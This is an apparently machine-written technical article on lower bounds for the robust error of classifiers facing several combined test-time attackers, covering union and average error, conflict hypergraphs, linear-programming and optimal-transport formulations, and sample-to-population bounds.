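# Limits on robustness when several attackers perturb the inputs of one classifier

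## What it means for several attackers to face one classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A spam filter takes an email and returns "spam" or "not spam". A car's road-sign reader takes a camera image and returns "stop", "25 mph" and so on. Engineers usually build a classifier by training it on labelled examples, and they judge it by its error, the share of new inputs it labels wrongly.

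That figure assumes that nobody tampers with the inputs. A test-time attacker alters an input after training has ended to cause a wrong answer. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this evasion in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and separates it from poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself. Researchers showed as early as 2004 that altered emails could get past simple spam filters, and others later fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on real signs. Commercial cars have been harder to fool. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks on four car models. Some attacks hid a sign from a particular car every time, but 28 of the 30 combinations tested had no effect. One likely reason is that many of these systems keep a sign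 in memory once they have detected it, so the attacker has to hide it throughout the approach. The car's safety therefore depends only partly on a limit on the classifier.

### Robust error, optimal loss and certificates

Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct label. The perturbation set $N(x)$ holds all the altered versions of $x$ that the attacker can produce, including $x$ itself. For someone with a handful of stickers, it holds every photograph of that sign with the stickers in every possible position. The robust error of a classifier $f$ is

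$$R(f;N)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x)}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\neq y\}\Big].$$

For each sign $x$, the attacker searches all of $N(x)$ for a version that $f$ misclassifies, and the sign counts as an error if at least one exists. The expectation averages these errors over signs. Because $x$ belongs to $N(x)$, robust error is never lower than ordinary error.

A classifier may also answer at random, giving label $y$ with probability $h(x)_y$. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, include these randomised classifiers and define the optimal loss as

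$$L^*(N)=\inf_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{x'\in N(x)}\big(1-h(x')_y\big)\Big],$$

where $h$ ranges over every possible classifier. (For a finite data set, a linear program gives the exact value.) Any given neural network design can express only some of these functions, and searching through fewer functions cannot turn up a lower minimum. So $L^*$ is a floor under the robust error of every design.

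A certificate is a proof that a classifier's answer on a given input stays the same for every alteration in a stated set, though that answer may be wrong. If a classifier is both correct and certified on a share $c$ of inputs, its robust error is at most $1-c$. Robust error cannot be below the floor $L^*$, so $c$ cannot exceed $1-L^*$.

### Measuring the size of an alteration

To prove anything, one has to state exactly what $N(x)$ contains. Most of the literature treats an image as a list of numbers and limits the size of the change $\delta=x'-x$, using one of three measures:

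$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

An $\ell_1$ attack is limited by the sum of its absolute changes to the input's coordinates, an $\ell_2$ attack by the Euclidean length of its change, and an $\ell_\infty$ attack by its largest change to any one coordinate. For example, suppose an image consists of three brightness values, (120, 80, 200), on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Changing it to (122, 77, 206) means adding $\delta=(2,-3,6)$. The absolute changes sum to 11, the length is $\sqrt{4+9+36}=7$, and the largest single change is 6. If three attackers have limits of 9 in $\ell_1$, 7 in $\ell_2$ and 5 in $\ell_\infty$, only the $\ell_2$ attacker can make this change.

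| Altered input | Change | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (120, 80, 209) | (0, 0, 9) | 9 | 9 | 9 | only the $\ell_1$ attacker |
| (122, 77, 206) | (2, −3, 6) | 11 | 7 | 6 | only the $\ell_2$ attacker |
| (125, 85, 205) | (5, 5, 5) | 15 | 8.7 | 5 | only the $\ell_\infty$ attacker |

The $\ell_1$ attacker does best by concentrating its change on a few coordinates, and the $\ell_\infty$ attacker by spreading its change across all of them. This difference grows with the number of coordinates. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 3,072 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. *S2O* (2026), a paper on training robust networks, includes a setting with limits of 12 in $\ell_1$, 1.5 in $\ell_2$ and 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$. The $\ell_1$ attacker can then switch twelve numbers from 0 to 1. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker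 can shift all 3,072 by about 0.03, a summed change of about 96, which is eight times the $\ell_1$ limit.

These limits are assumptions about the attacker. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the choice of measure and radius is part of the model, and that no ball defined this way fully describes what looks similar to a person. For example, a slight rotation of a sign is barely visible but can be a very large change in all three measures.

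### A weakness of one model and a limit on all of them

If a sticker pattern makes one traffic-sign classifier misread nine stop signs in ten, that classifier has a weakness, but one trained differently might resist the same stickers. NIST's account of the field describes many such weaknesses. Researchers published defences that they had tested against weak attacks, and stronger attacks broke those defences.

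Robustness is limited when an attacker can make examples of different classes identical. Suppose the attacker can turn a photograph of a stop sign and a photograph of a speed-limit sign into the same picture. This picture is a conflict, meaning an altered input that could have come from two or more classes. The classifier must treat it the same way whichever sign it came from. If it answers "stop" with probability $p$, it is right about the stop sign with probability at most $p$ and about the speed-limit sign with probability at most $1-p$. If both signs are equally likely, no classifier can have a robust error below one half on this pair. Better training does not help, because the picture no longer shows which sign it came from. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, derived bounds of this kind, which depend on the geometry of the classes and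 hold for any classifier. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) traces how this approach spread from problems with two classes to problems with many.

A high error under attack is poor evidence of a limit on robustness. On a three-class version of CIFAR-10, Dai, Ding and colleagues trained a network to resist $\ell_2$ attacks and could not get its error much below 0.6 at an attack strength where the optimal loss was close to 0. For the full ten classes, the best certified models they found had errors of 0.6 and 0.8 at $\ell_2$ limits of 1.0 and 2.0, where the optimal loss was 0. These numbers date from 2023, and the comparison needs some care because the optimal loss is for a fixed set of training images, which a classifier could in principle memorise. Still, the errors came from the models and their training, not from the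 data.

### Four ways in which attackers combine

Let there be $n$ attackers with perturbation sets $N_1,\dots,N_n$. In the simplest arrangement each input meets only one of them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, measure this case in two ways, the union error and the average error:

$$R_{\text{union}}(f)=R(f;\,N_1\cup\dots\cup N_n),\qquad R_{\text{avg}}(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n R(f;N_i).$$

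The union error is the classifier's error when the most harmful attacker for each input perturbs that input. The average error is the mean of the robust errors against each attacker separately. It is also the expected error when one attacker is picked at random, with equal odds and independently of the input.

The union error is never smaller than the average error. The union contains all of $N_i(x)$, so the union attacker succeeds on every input where attacker $i$ does. Hence $R(f;N_i)\le R_{\text{union}}(f)$ for every $i$, which means the union error is at least the largest of the separate errors, and so at least their average. If attacker A can defeat the classifier on 20 signs out of 100 and attacker B on 30, the average error is 25%. The union error is 30% if A's signs are all among B's, and 50% if the two groups have no sign in common.

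Tramèr and Boneh consider the union error more natural for measuring security, and the average error clearer for showing a trade-off between attacks. Any lower bound on the average error is also a lower bound on the union error. Current defences are still designed to reduce the union error. For example, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, train against the worst alteration across $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ limits.

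Training one specialist per attacker and combining them does not guarantee robustness. Tramèr and Boneh point out that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one attack, may be robust to neither. Zhang and Wang build a system of specialists with a router that picks one for each input, and they warn that an attacker can push the router towards a specialist that is weak against the attack being used. Because the router is part of $f$, the robust error of $f$ includes errors caused this way.

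Attackers can also work on the same input one after another, which is called composition. For example, one person puts stickers on the sign and another dazzles the camera. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, write the result as $A_{\pi(n)}(\cdots A_{\pi(1)}(x))$, where $\pi$ is the order of the attacks, which can change the outcome. With two attackers in a fixed order, the reachable inputs are those in $N_2(z)$ for some $z$ in $N_1(x)$. Either attacker may leave the input alone, so this set contains both $N_1(x)$ and $N_2(x)$, and the robust error against composition is at least the union error. It can be larger because composition can also reach inputs that neither attacker can reach alone. In the three-number example, the $\ell_\infty$ attacker followed by the $\ell_1$ attacker can reach one such input, (125, 85, 214).

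Sometimes each attacker controls only part of the input. A car may combine a camera, a laser scanner and a stored map, and an attacker who has tampered with the map cannot touch the camera. If the input is $(x_1,\dots,x_m)$ and attacker $i$ can alter only $x_i$, the joint set is the product $N_1(x_1)\times\dots\times N_m(x_m)$. *MMCert* (2024) gives certificates for this case, with a separate limit on how much each channel can be altered. For a network of sensors that report to a decision centre, *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2014) proves that once half of the sensors are hostile, the centre can do no better than ignore the reports and rely on the prior odds.

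The defender may not know which attackers are present. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes a company that trains its model against the known attacks and deploys it, after which a research group publishes a new type of attack that the model does not resist. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish this from the case in which the defender knows the full list of attacks in advance. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) considers a harder case, in which nobody can write down the set of perturbations exactly, such as all images that a human eye cannot tell apart.

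Not knowing which attackers will come changes which classifier the defender is able to find, but it does not change the lower bound $L^*$, which depends on the attackers who actually come. A defender who has only a list of possible attackers and wants a guarantee has to defend against the union of all the attackers on it.

### Why coordinated attackers amount to one

Suppose the attackers all want the classifier to give a wrong answer and can coordinate. Let $N^*(x)$ be the set of all altered inputs they can produce together. This is the union of their individual sets if one of them acts on each input, the composed set if they act in turn, and the product if each controls one part of the input. The classifier receives a single altered input from $N^*(x)$, so one attacker who can choose freely from $N^*(x)$ can do at least as much harm as the team. The team can also do as much harm as that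 attacker, because some joint plan produces each member of $N^*(x)$ and coordinated attackers can agree on it. Choosing plans at random doesn't help the team, because the average loss over several altered inputs is never higher than the loss on the worst of them. Every classifier therefore has the same robust error against the team as against the single attacker, and so the optimal losses are also equal.

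In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) state formally that attackers who share an objective and coordinate are equivalent to one attacker whose set of moves is the product of theirs. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) had already used this reduction to train image models, combining several attack types into one set and taking the worst case over it.

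Theorems about one attacker thus carry over if they hold for sets shaped like $N^*(x)$. The definition of optimal loss above applies unchanged, because it requires only that the set contain $x$. A theorem about $\ell_2$ balls does not transfer to the union of an $\ell_2$ ball and another set. The average error needs one extra step, because the attacker is chosen at random. If we split every example into $n$ equally likely copies and give copy $i$ the set $N_i(x)$, the robust error on this enlarged problem equals the average error on the original one.

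If the attackers don't coordinate, the equivalence holds in only one direction. They cannot produce anything outside $N^*(x)$, so a guarantee against the coordinated team also holds against them. But an impossibility result for the team may not apply to them, because they may miss the combination of perturbations that fools the classifier, and attackers with different aims may interfere with each other.

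### The shape of the combined set

After the reduction, only the shape of $N^*(x)$ is specific to having several attackers. Two $\ell_2$ attackers with limits of 5 and 7 pose no new problem, because the union of their sets is the larger ball, and if they act in turn, they are equivalent to one $\ell_2$ attacker with a limit of 12. The problem is new when each attacker's set contains points outside the other's, as in the table above.

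If the data consist of two equally likely examples, a stop sign at (120, 80, 200) and a speed-limit sign at (125, 85, 214), the examples differ by (5, 5, 14). Their summed difference is 24 and their largest difference is 14. The earlier $\ell_1$ attacker, with a limit of 9, can make two examples identical only if their summed difference is at most 18. The earlier $\ell_\infty$ attacker, with a limit of 5, can do so only if their largest difference is at most 10. Both differences exceed these thresholds, so for each attacker there is a classifier that makes no errors against that attacker alone.

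When both attackers are present, the $\ell_1$ attacker can add 9 to the last value of the stop sign, giving (120, 80, 209), and the $\ell_\infty$ attacker can reach the same point by subtracting 5 from every value of the speed-limit sign. This is a cross-conflict, a conflict in which different attackers move the two examples. The optimal loss against the union rises from 0 to one half.

The average error is no better. When the attackers exchange roles, they meet again at (125, 85, 205). Two of the four pairings of a sign with an attacker coincide at each meeting point, and a classifier can get at most one of those two right. Its average error is therefore at least one half, which is what guessing achieves. Tramèr and Boneh call two such attack types mutually exclusive perturbations.

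## The exact limit for a finite data set

Suppose a data set has two equally likely points in the plane, (0, 0) from class 0 and (1, 1) from class 1. Attacker A can shift a point horizontally by up to 1, and attacker B can shift it vertically by up to 1. A classifier that predicts class 0 when the vertical coordinate is below one half, and class 1 otherwise, makes no errors against A alone because A cannot change that coordinate. The same rule applied to the horizontal coordinate makes no errors against B alone. The optimal loss against each attacker separately is therefore 0.

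When either attacker may act, two inputs become ambiguous. The input (1, 0) is either the class 0 point after A has moved it right or the class 1 point after B has moved it down. The input (0, 1) is either the class 0 point after B has moved it up or the class 1 point after A has moved it left. As with the two road signs, a classifier can be right about at most one of the two possibilities at each input, so its average error is at least one half. The union error is at least as large, and a coin toss achieves one half on both measures, so A and B are mutually exclusive perturbations.

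Now replace B with attacker C, who shifts points horizontally by up to one half. C's optimal loss is also 0, but A can already do everything that C can, so the joint optimal loss of A and C is still 0. Both pairs have separate limits of 0 and 0, yet one pair has a joint limit of 0 and the other a joint limit of one half. The joint limit therefore cannot be read off the separate limits. It depends on which altered inputs coincide. (This example is a direct calculation from the definitions, as are the cross-conflict tests below. Neither comes from a published paper.)

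### From overlapping sets to a linear program

Dai and colleagues compute the optimal loss of any finite data set from its overlaps. Their method has four steps.

1. Each labelled example $v=(x,y)$ becomes a vertex with probability $p_v$. In a data set of 1,000 images, every $p_v$ is 1/1000.
2. Any group of examples from different classes becomes a hyperedge if a single altered input lies in all of their perturbation sets. An edge of an ordinary graph joins two vertices, whereas a hyperedge can join any number. A single example also counts as a hyperedge. The whole structure is the conflict hypergraph.
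3. Each hyperedge gives a constraint. Let $q_v=\min_{x'\in N(x)}h(x')_y$ be the probability that classifier $h$ is right about $v$ after the most harmful alteration. Suppose all members of a hyperedge $e$ can become $x'$. Their labels differ, and the probabilities that $h$ gives to the labels at $x'$ add up to 1, so $\sum_{v\in e}q_v\le 1$.
4. Let $B$ be a table with one row per hyperedge and one column per example, with a 1 where the example belongs to the hyperedge and a 0 elsewhere. Then

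$$1-L^*=\max_q\; p\cdot q\quad\text{subject to}\quad q\ge 0,\;\; Bq\le 1 .$$

This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly.

The constraints imply that no classifier can beat this value. Some classifier reaches it, because any $q$ that satisfies the constraints can be turned into a classifier. At an altered input $x'$, this classifier gives each class a probability equal to the largest $q_v$ among the examples of that class that could have become $x'$, or 0 if there are none. The examples that supply these maxima can all become $x'$, so they form a hyperedge and their $q_v$ add up to at most 1. Any leftover probability can go to any class. The classifier is then right about each $v$ with probability at least $q_v$, whatever the attacker does.

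Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here it is

$$\min_z\;\sum_e z_e\quad\text{subject to}\quad z\ge 0,\;\; B^{\mathsf T}z\ge p ,$$

and its solution is an attack. The program puts a weight $z_e$ on each hyperedge so that the weights covering an example add up to at least its probability. The attacker picks one altered input $x'_e$ for each hyperedge that all of its members can become. If the weights covering $v$ add up to exactly $p_v$, the attacker turns $v$ into $x'_e$ with probability $z_e/p_v$. All members of $e$ then arrive at $x'_e$ equally often, and the classifier can be right about only one of them at a time. Its accuracy is at most $\sum_e z_e$.

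For attackers A and B in the opening example, the two points form one hyperedge. A weight of one half on it covers both points, which limits accuracy to one half. In the attack, A moves the class 0 point to (1, 0) and B moves the class 1 point there too.

### Three classes and a randomised classifier

Randomising can lower the optimal loss when there are three classes, but not when there are two. Dai and colleagues give a minimal example with three equally likely examples $u$, $v$ and $w$, each from a different class. The attacker can turn any two of them into the same input, but not all three. For instance, they could be the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, with an $\ell_2$ attacker whose limit lies between 0.5 and 0.577. The attacker can move any two corners to the midpoint of their side, but cannot move all three to the centre.

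The constraints are $q_u+q_v\le1$, $q_u+q_w\le1$ and $q_v+q_w\le1$. Adding them gives $q_u+q_v+q_w\le\frac32$, so accuracy is at most one half. A randomised classifier reaches this bound if, at each midpoint, it picks with equal probability between the two classes whose examples can be perturbed to that point. A deterministic classifier can be robustly correct on at most one of the three examples, since any two of them conflict, so its loss is at least two thirds.

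The coin helps only if the attacker must choose the alteration before the toss. The best attack puts a weight of 1/6 on each pair, so it moves every example to each of its two midpoints half of the time. If the attacker's limit rises above 0.577, the attacker can move all three examples to the centre, the constraint becomes $q_u+q_v+q_w\le1$, and the loss is two thirds for randomised classifiers too. Randomising also stops helping if one example has a probability above one half, because always answering with its class is then optimal.

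Allowing randomised classifiers also has a practical advantage, because solving the linear program is enough to find the best one. With more than two classes, finding the best deterministic classifier means finding the heaviest set of examples with no conflicts among them, which is NP-hard.

### Which overlaps to check when there are several attackers

The method works for perturbation sets of any shape. To find the lowest possible union error, one replaces $N(x)$ with $N_1(x)\cup\dots\cup N_n(x)$ and lists the overlaps again. To find the lowest average error, one solves the same program on the enlarged problem described earlier, which has one copy of each example per attacker.

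Two unions overlap when a set in one overlaps a set in the other. For attackers A and B and two examples from different classes, there are four cases to check: A moves both, B moves both, A moves the first while B moves the second, and B moves the first while A moves the second. If both attackers have norm limits, the two mixed cases have the same result, because reversing every change turns one into the other. That leaves three tests per pair of examples. For $n$ such attackers, there are $n(n+1)/2$ tests per pair, or six for three attackers.

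Suppose an $\ell_\infty$ attacker has radius $a$, an $\ell_1$ attacker has radius $b$, and the two examples differ by $\delta_i$ in coordinate $i$.

| Who moves the two examples | They conflict if |
|---|---|
| the $\ell_\infty$ attacker moves both | $\max_i\lvert\delta_i\rvert\le 2a$ |
| the $\ell_1$ attacker moves both | $\sum_i\lvert\delta_i\rvert\le 2b$ |
| each attacker moves one | $\sum_i\max(\lvert\delta_i\rvert-a,\,0)\le b$ |

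The last row is the cross-conflict test. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker can narrow the gap in every coordinate at once by up to $a$, which leaves $\max(|\delta_i|-a,0)$ in coordinate $i$. The $\ell_1$ attacker must close the remaining gaps, and can do so if they sum to at most $b$.

For example, let two images differ by 1 in one coordinate and by 0.1 in 99 others, with $a=0.1$ and $b=1$. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker alone creates no conflict because the largest difference, 1, exceeds $2a=0.2$. The $\ell_1$ attacker alone creates none because the differences sum to $1+9.9=10.9$, which exceeds $2b=2$. But the cross-conflict sum is $0.9+99\times0=0.9$, which is below $b=1$, so the two attackers together create a conflict. If these two images are the whole data set and equally likely, the optimal loss rises from 0 to one half. To create this conflict alone, the $\ell_\infty$ attacker would need a radius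 of 0.5, five times $a$, and the $\ell_1$ attacker would need a radius of 5.45.

By the same argument, there is a cross-conflict between an $\ell_\infty$ attacker of radius $a$ and an $\ell_2$ attacker of radius $r$ if $\sum_i\max(|\delta_i|-a,0)^2\le r^2$. If the first attacker is instead an $\ell_1$ attacker of radius $b$, its best strategy is to trim the largest differences down to a common level $t$ until it has used its budget $b$. The condition then becomes $\sum_i\min(|\delta_i|,t)^2\le r^2$.

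Larger groups of examples require more checks. With two attackers and three examples, there are eight ways to assign attackers to examples, and the group is a hyperedge if any of them leads to a common input. Leaving these groups out still gives a valid lower bound on error, because removing constraints cannot lower the computed accuracy.

Cross-conflicts also determine how far the joint limit can rise above the separate ones. Suppose that for every overlapping group, one attacker alone could move all the members together. Let $q^{(i)}$ be an optimal solution against attacker $i$ alone, and set $q_v=\max\big(0,\,1-\sum_i(1-q^{(i)}_v)\big)$. This is no larger than any $q^{(i)}_v$, so it satisfies every attacker's constraints, and its loss is at most the sum of the separate losses. Two attackers with separate limits of 3% and 4% would then have a joint limit between 4% and 7%. The joint limit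 can exceed 7% only if some conflicts need both attackers.

Published computations of the optimal loss have treated one attacker at a time, rather than a union of attackers. Dai and colleagues treat an $\ell_2$ attacker, and the transport papers below that compute limits for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attackers do so separately. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* uses the union, but only for training, and its search for the worst alteration is approximate.

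### Optimal losses on real images

MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits, each a 28 by 28 greyscale image. Dai and colleagues computed the optimal loss for distinguishing the digits 1, 4 and 7 under $\ell_2$ attacks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an $\ell_2$ limit of 3 lets the attacker turn nine pixels from black to white.

| $\ell_2$ limit | All training images | 1,000 training images per digit | 1,000 test images per digit |
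|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 2.60% | 1.93% | 1.49% |
| 3 | 10.98% | 8.77% | 7.73% |
| 3.5 | 25.87% | 22.83% | 21.81% |
| 4 | not reported | 40.83% | 39.87% |

The loss rises steeply once the limit is large enough for neighbouring images to conflict, which happens under an $\ell_2$ attack when their distance is at most twice the limit. The average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another digit ranges from 4.33 for the digit 1 to 7.07 for the digit 0. For CIFAR-10, the averages range from 8.22 to 10.91. A few pairs of classes account for most of the difficulty. At a limit of 3 on MNIST, the losses for the pairs (4, 9) and (7, 9) are much higher than for any other pair. At a limit of 4 on CIFAR-10, the hardest pair is birds and deer.

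Trained models fell far short of the optimal loss. On all ten MNIST digits, the best certified models that Dai and colleagues found had errors of 0.27 at a perturbation limit of 1.52 and 0.44 at a limit of 2.0, where the optimal loss was at or near 0. On three CIFAR-10 classes, larger networks reduced the error only at a limit of 1, the smallest they tried. Removing the training images that even an optimal classifier could not always get right raised the error from 0.57 to 0.64 at a limit of 3. The model errors date from 2023 and are out of date, but the optimal losses still hold because they depend only on the images and the attacker.

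Although nobody has published the joint limit, these distances give an idea of its size. The previous section's three limits for CIFAR-10 were 12 in $\ell_1$, 1.5 in $\ell_2$ and 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$. Because no coordinate can differ by more than 1, these limits bound the $\ell_2$ distance between two conflicting images. The bound is 3.93 for a cross-conflict between the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attackers and just under 5 across all six tests, so every pair of images that conflicts under the three attackers also conflicts under a single $\ell_2$ attacker with a limit of 2.5. Dai and colleagues report an optimal loss of 0 at a limit of 2.0, and the typical distance to another class is above 8. The joint limit on the CIFAR-10 training images is therefore probably close to 0 as well. If so, something other than conflicts among those images causes the errors of models trained against all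 three attacks.

### The same limit as a transport problem

The linear program belongs to a line of work that began with two classes. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, treat the problem as one of moving one class onto the other. Optimal transport is the study of the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. They set the cost of pairing an example from class 1 with an example from class $-1$ at 0 if the perturbation sets of the two overlap and at 1 if they do not. If the classes are equally likely and $C$ is the cheapest total cost, then

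$$C=1-2L^*,\qquad\text{so}\qquad L^*=\frac{1-C}{2}.$$

For a finite data set with $k$ examples per class, the optimal loss depends on the size of a maximum matching, which is the largest number $m$ of conflicting pairs that have no example in common. A deterministic classifier makes at least one error on each pair, so its loss is at least $m/(2k)$, and the theorem shows that some classifier achieves this bound. With 2,000 images per class and $m = 400$, the optimal loss is 10%.

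The theorem holds for any closed, non-empty perturbation sets that vary with the input in a mildly regular way. A union of several norm balls qualifies, so the theorem covers two-class problems with several attackers. Each cross-conflict adds another allowed pair to the matching.

Bhagoji and colleagues applied it to class 3 against class 7 in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. Under $\ell_2$ attacks, their robust training stopped converging when the limit on the attacker's perturbation exceeded 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 was the hardest to train on even though its two classes were the best separated, in that an attacker needed by far the largest limit there to force the best possible classifier down to guessing.

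With more than two classes, pairing is not enough, because three or more classes can pile up on one input. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, build on an equivalence that handles this. Let $\mu_i$ be the distribution of class $i$, scaled so that all classes together have mass 1. The attacker moves each $\mu_i$ to some $\tilde\mu_i$ within the allowed distance. At each input, the best classifier answers with the class that has the most mass there. Its accuracy is the total mass of the smallest envelope $\lambda$ that lies above every $\tilde\mu_i$, and the attacker tries to make this envelope small:

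$$1-L^*=\min_{\lambda,\tilde\mu}\;\lambda(\mathcal X)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lambda\ge\tilde\mu_i\ \text{ for every class } i .$$

If two equally likely classes end up with identical distributions, the envelope has mass one half. On a finite data set, the envelope formulation becomes the dual linear program above. The two approaches were developed independently.

Networks usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is $-\log$ of the probability given to the correct class, and the transport results originally covered only the share of errors. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* extends them to cross-entropy and other losses. The constraints stay the same, and only the objective changes:

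$$\min_{\psi}\;-\sum_v p_v\log\psi_v\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{v\in e}\psi_v\le1\ \text{ for every hyperedge } e .$$

The minimum loss for two conflicting examples with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 depends on the loss function. A classifier that minimises errors always gets the rarer example wrong, for a loss of 0.1. One that minimises cross-entropy gives the examples probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for a loss of 0.325. The error-based limit is always a valid lower bound for cross-entropy, but here it is less than a third of the minimum cross-entropy. The general theorem allows any cost function that meets mild conditions, including one that is 0 inside a union of norm balls and infinite outside it. The paper's computations use 50 images each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, and treat an $\ell_2$ attacker and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker separately.

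### The cost of computing the limit

The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images in ten equal classes, which gives about 1.1 billion pairs from different classes. Running one cross-conflict test on every pair takes about 3.5 trillion coordinate comparisons, which is a small job for a modern graphics processor.

Larger groups make the exact limit hard to compute. Penka (2024), in *Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification*, counts more than $10^{20}$ possible groups for ten classes with only 100 examples each. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ limit of 4, Dai and colleagues' method took about three minutes with pairs only and almost three hours when groups of three were added. With groups of four, it did not finish within a day.

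On the data sets above, larger groups rarely mattered. At a limit of 3 on CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues found 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, and none of them changed the computed bound. Their upper bound on the optimal loss, calculated from the pairs, nearly matched the lower bound at small limits. On García Trillos and colleagues' MNIST and CIFAR-10 samples, with 100 images per class, stopping at pairs or at groups of three made almost no difference as long as the optimal loss stayed below about 0.3.

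Above that level the results began to diverge, especially for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Geometry may be part of the reason. The perturbation sets of an $\ell_\infty$ attacker are boxes with parallel sides, and if every two boxes in a group overlap, they all share a point. Three images that conflict in pairs therefore always conflict as a group of three, and leaving that group out makes the attacker look weaker.

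Penka studies two data sets for which the shortcut of stopping at small groups would seriously underestimate the optimal loss. One has ten artificial classes with heavy overlap, and the other has 30 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. Penka's alternative uses the fact that some optimal attack needs no more groups than there are examples, so 1,000 images need at most 1,000 of the $10^{20}$ groups. The algorithm starts with single examples and solves the small linear program. It then changes the groups that the solution uses by adding, exchanging or removing an example, and solves the program again. It may stop short of the optimum, but every intermediate result is a lower bound on the loss.

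García Trillos and colleagues offer another method, a version of Sinkhorn's algorithm, which adds a smoothing term to the transport problem. It gives slightly lower values than the linear program but still runs at attack strengths where the linear program becomes too slow.

Adding attackers adds conflicts, which makes the hypergraph denser and the computation slower. Large groups may also matter at smaller radii than they do for one attacker, but nobody has measured the size of this effect.

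### What a limit on a sample says about the population

All these numbers are computed as if the data set contained every input the classifier will ever receive. A deployed classifier receives new inputs, so its limit is the optimal loss on the population the data came from.

A positive limit on a sample carries over, with a margin. Take the classifier that is best for the population. On a random sample, its expected robust error equals the population's optimal loss $L^*(P)$. The best classifier for the sample does at least as well on that sample, so on average $L^*(\text{sample})\le L^*(P)$. Replacing one of the $n$ examples also changes the sample's optimal loss by at most $1/n$. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about quantities that no single observation can change by much, then gives, with confidence $1-\alpha$,

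$$L^*(P)\;\ge\;L^*(\text{sample})-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}} .$$

For the 3,000 MNIST test images in the table, the margin at 95% confidence is 2.2 percentage points. At an $\ell_2$ limit of 3, the sample's optimal loss is 7.7%. So no classifier can have a robust error below about 5.5% on the digits 1, 4 and 7 in general, provided the test images are a fair sample of them. The argument requires only that losses lie between 0 and 1, so it also holds for a union of attackers.

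A limit of 0 on a sample is much weaker evidence about the population. Suppose each input is a random number between 0 and 1 and its label is the result of an unrelated coin toss. No classifier can have an error rate below one half on this population, even without an attacker. But the numbers in any finite sample are all different, so a classifier that memorises them makes no errors on the sample, even against a weak enough attacker. Larger samples contain closer neighbours and therefore more conflicts. In the MNIST table, using all the training images instead of 1,000 per digit raises the optimal loss at a perturbation limit of 3 from 8.8% to 11.0%. The near-zero limits on CIFAR-10 may therefore understate the limits for photographs in general.

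It is harder to determine how quickly the sample value approaches the population value. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, prove that, under certain conditions, the fluctuations of the sample's optimal loss around its own average follow a normal distribution as the sample grows. They have to smooth the problem before they can centre the result on the population value. Standard statistical tools fail here except in low dimensions, and images have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Kim and Kwon also derive bounds on how many examples are needed.

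Their proofs rely on a cost that changes regularly with the size of an alteration, whereas a hard limit on the attacker can make the optimal loss jump. They illustrate this with three classes in the plane and an $\ell_1$ attacker with a limit of 1, who can only just move all three to the origin. Moving one class even slightly outwards separates it from the other two. If the classes are equally likely, the optimal loss then falls from two thirds to one third.

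For some populations, a formula gives the limit without sampling. Bhagoji and colleagues give such a formula for two Gaussian classes that differ only in their means. It requires the attacker's set of possible changes to be convex, meaning that the set contains the line segment between any two of its points. An $\ell_1$ ball and an $\ell_\infty$ ball are each convex, but their union is not convex unless one contains the other, so in that case the formula does not cover the two attackers together.

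## A simple task in which resisting one attacker means failing against another

For a task with mostly Gaussian features, Tramèr and Boneh proved in a few lines the exact limit on robustness to an $\ell_1$ and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker together. They took the task from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which had used it to study a single attacker.

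The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and an input has $d+1$ features:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p_0\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

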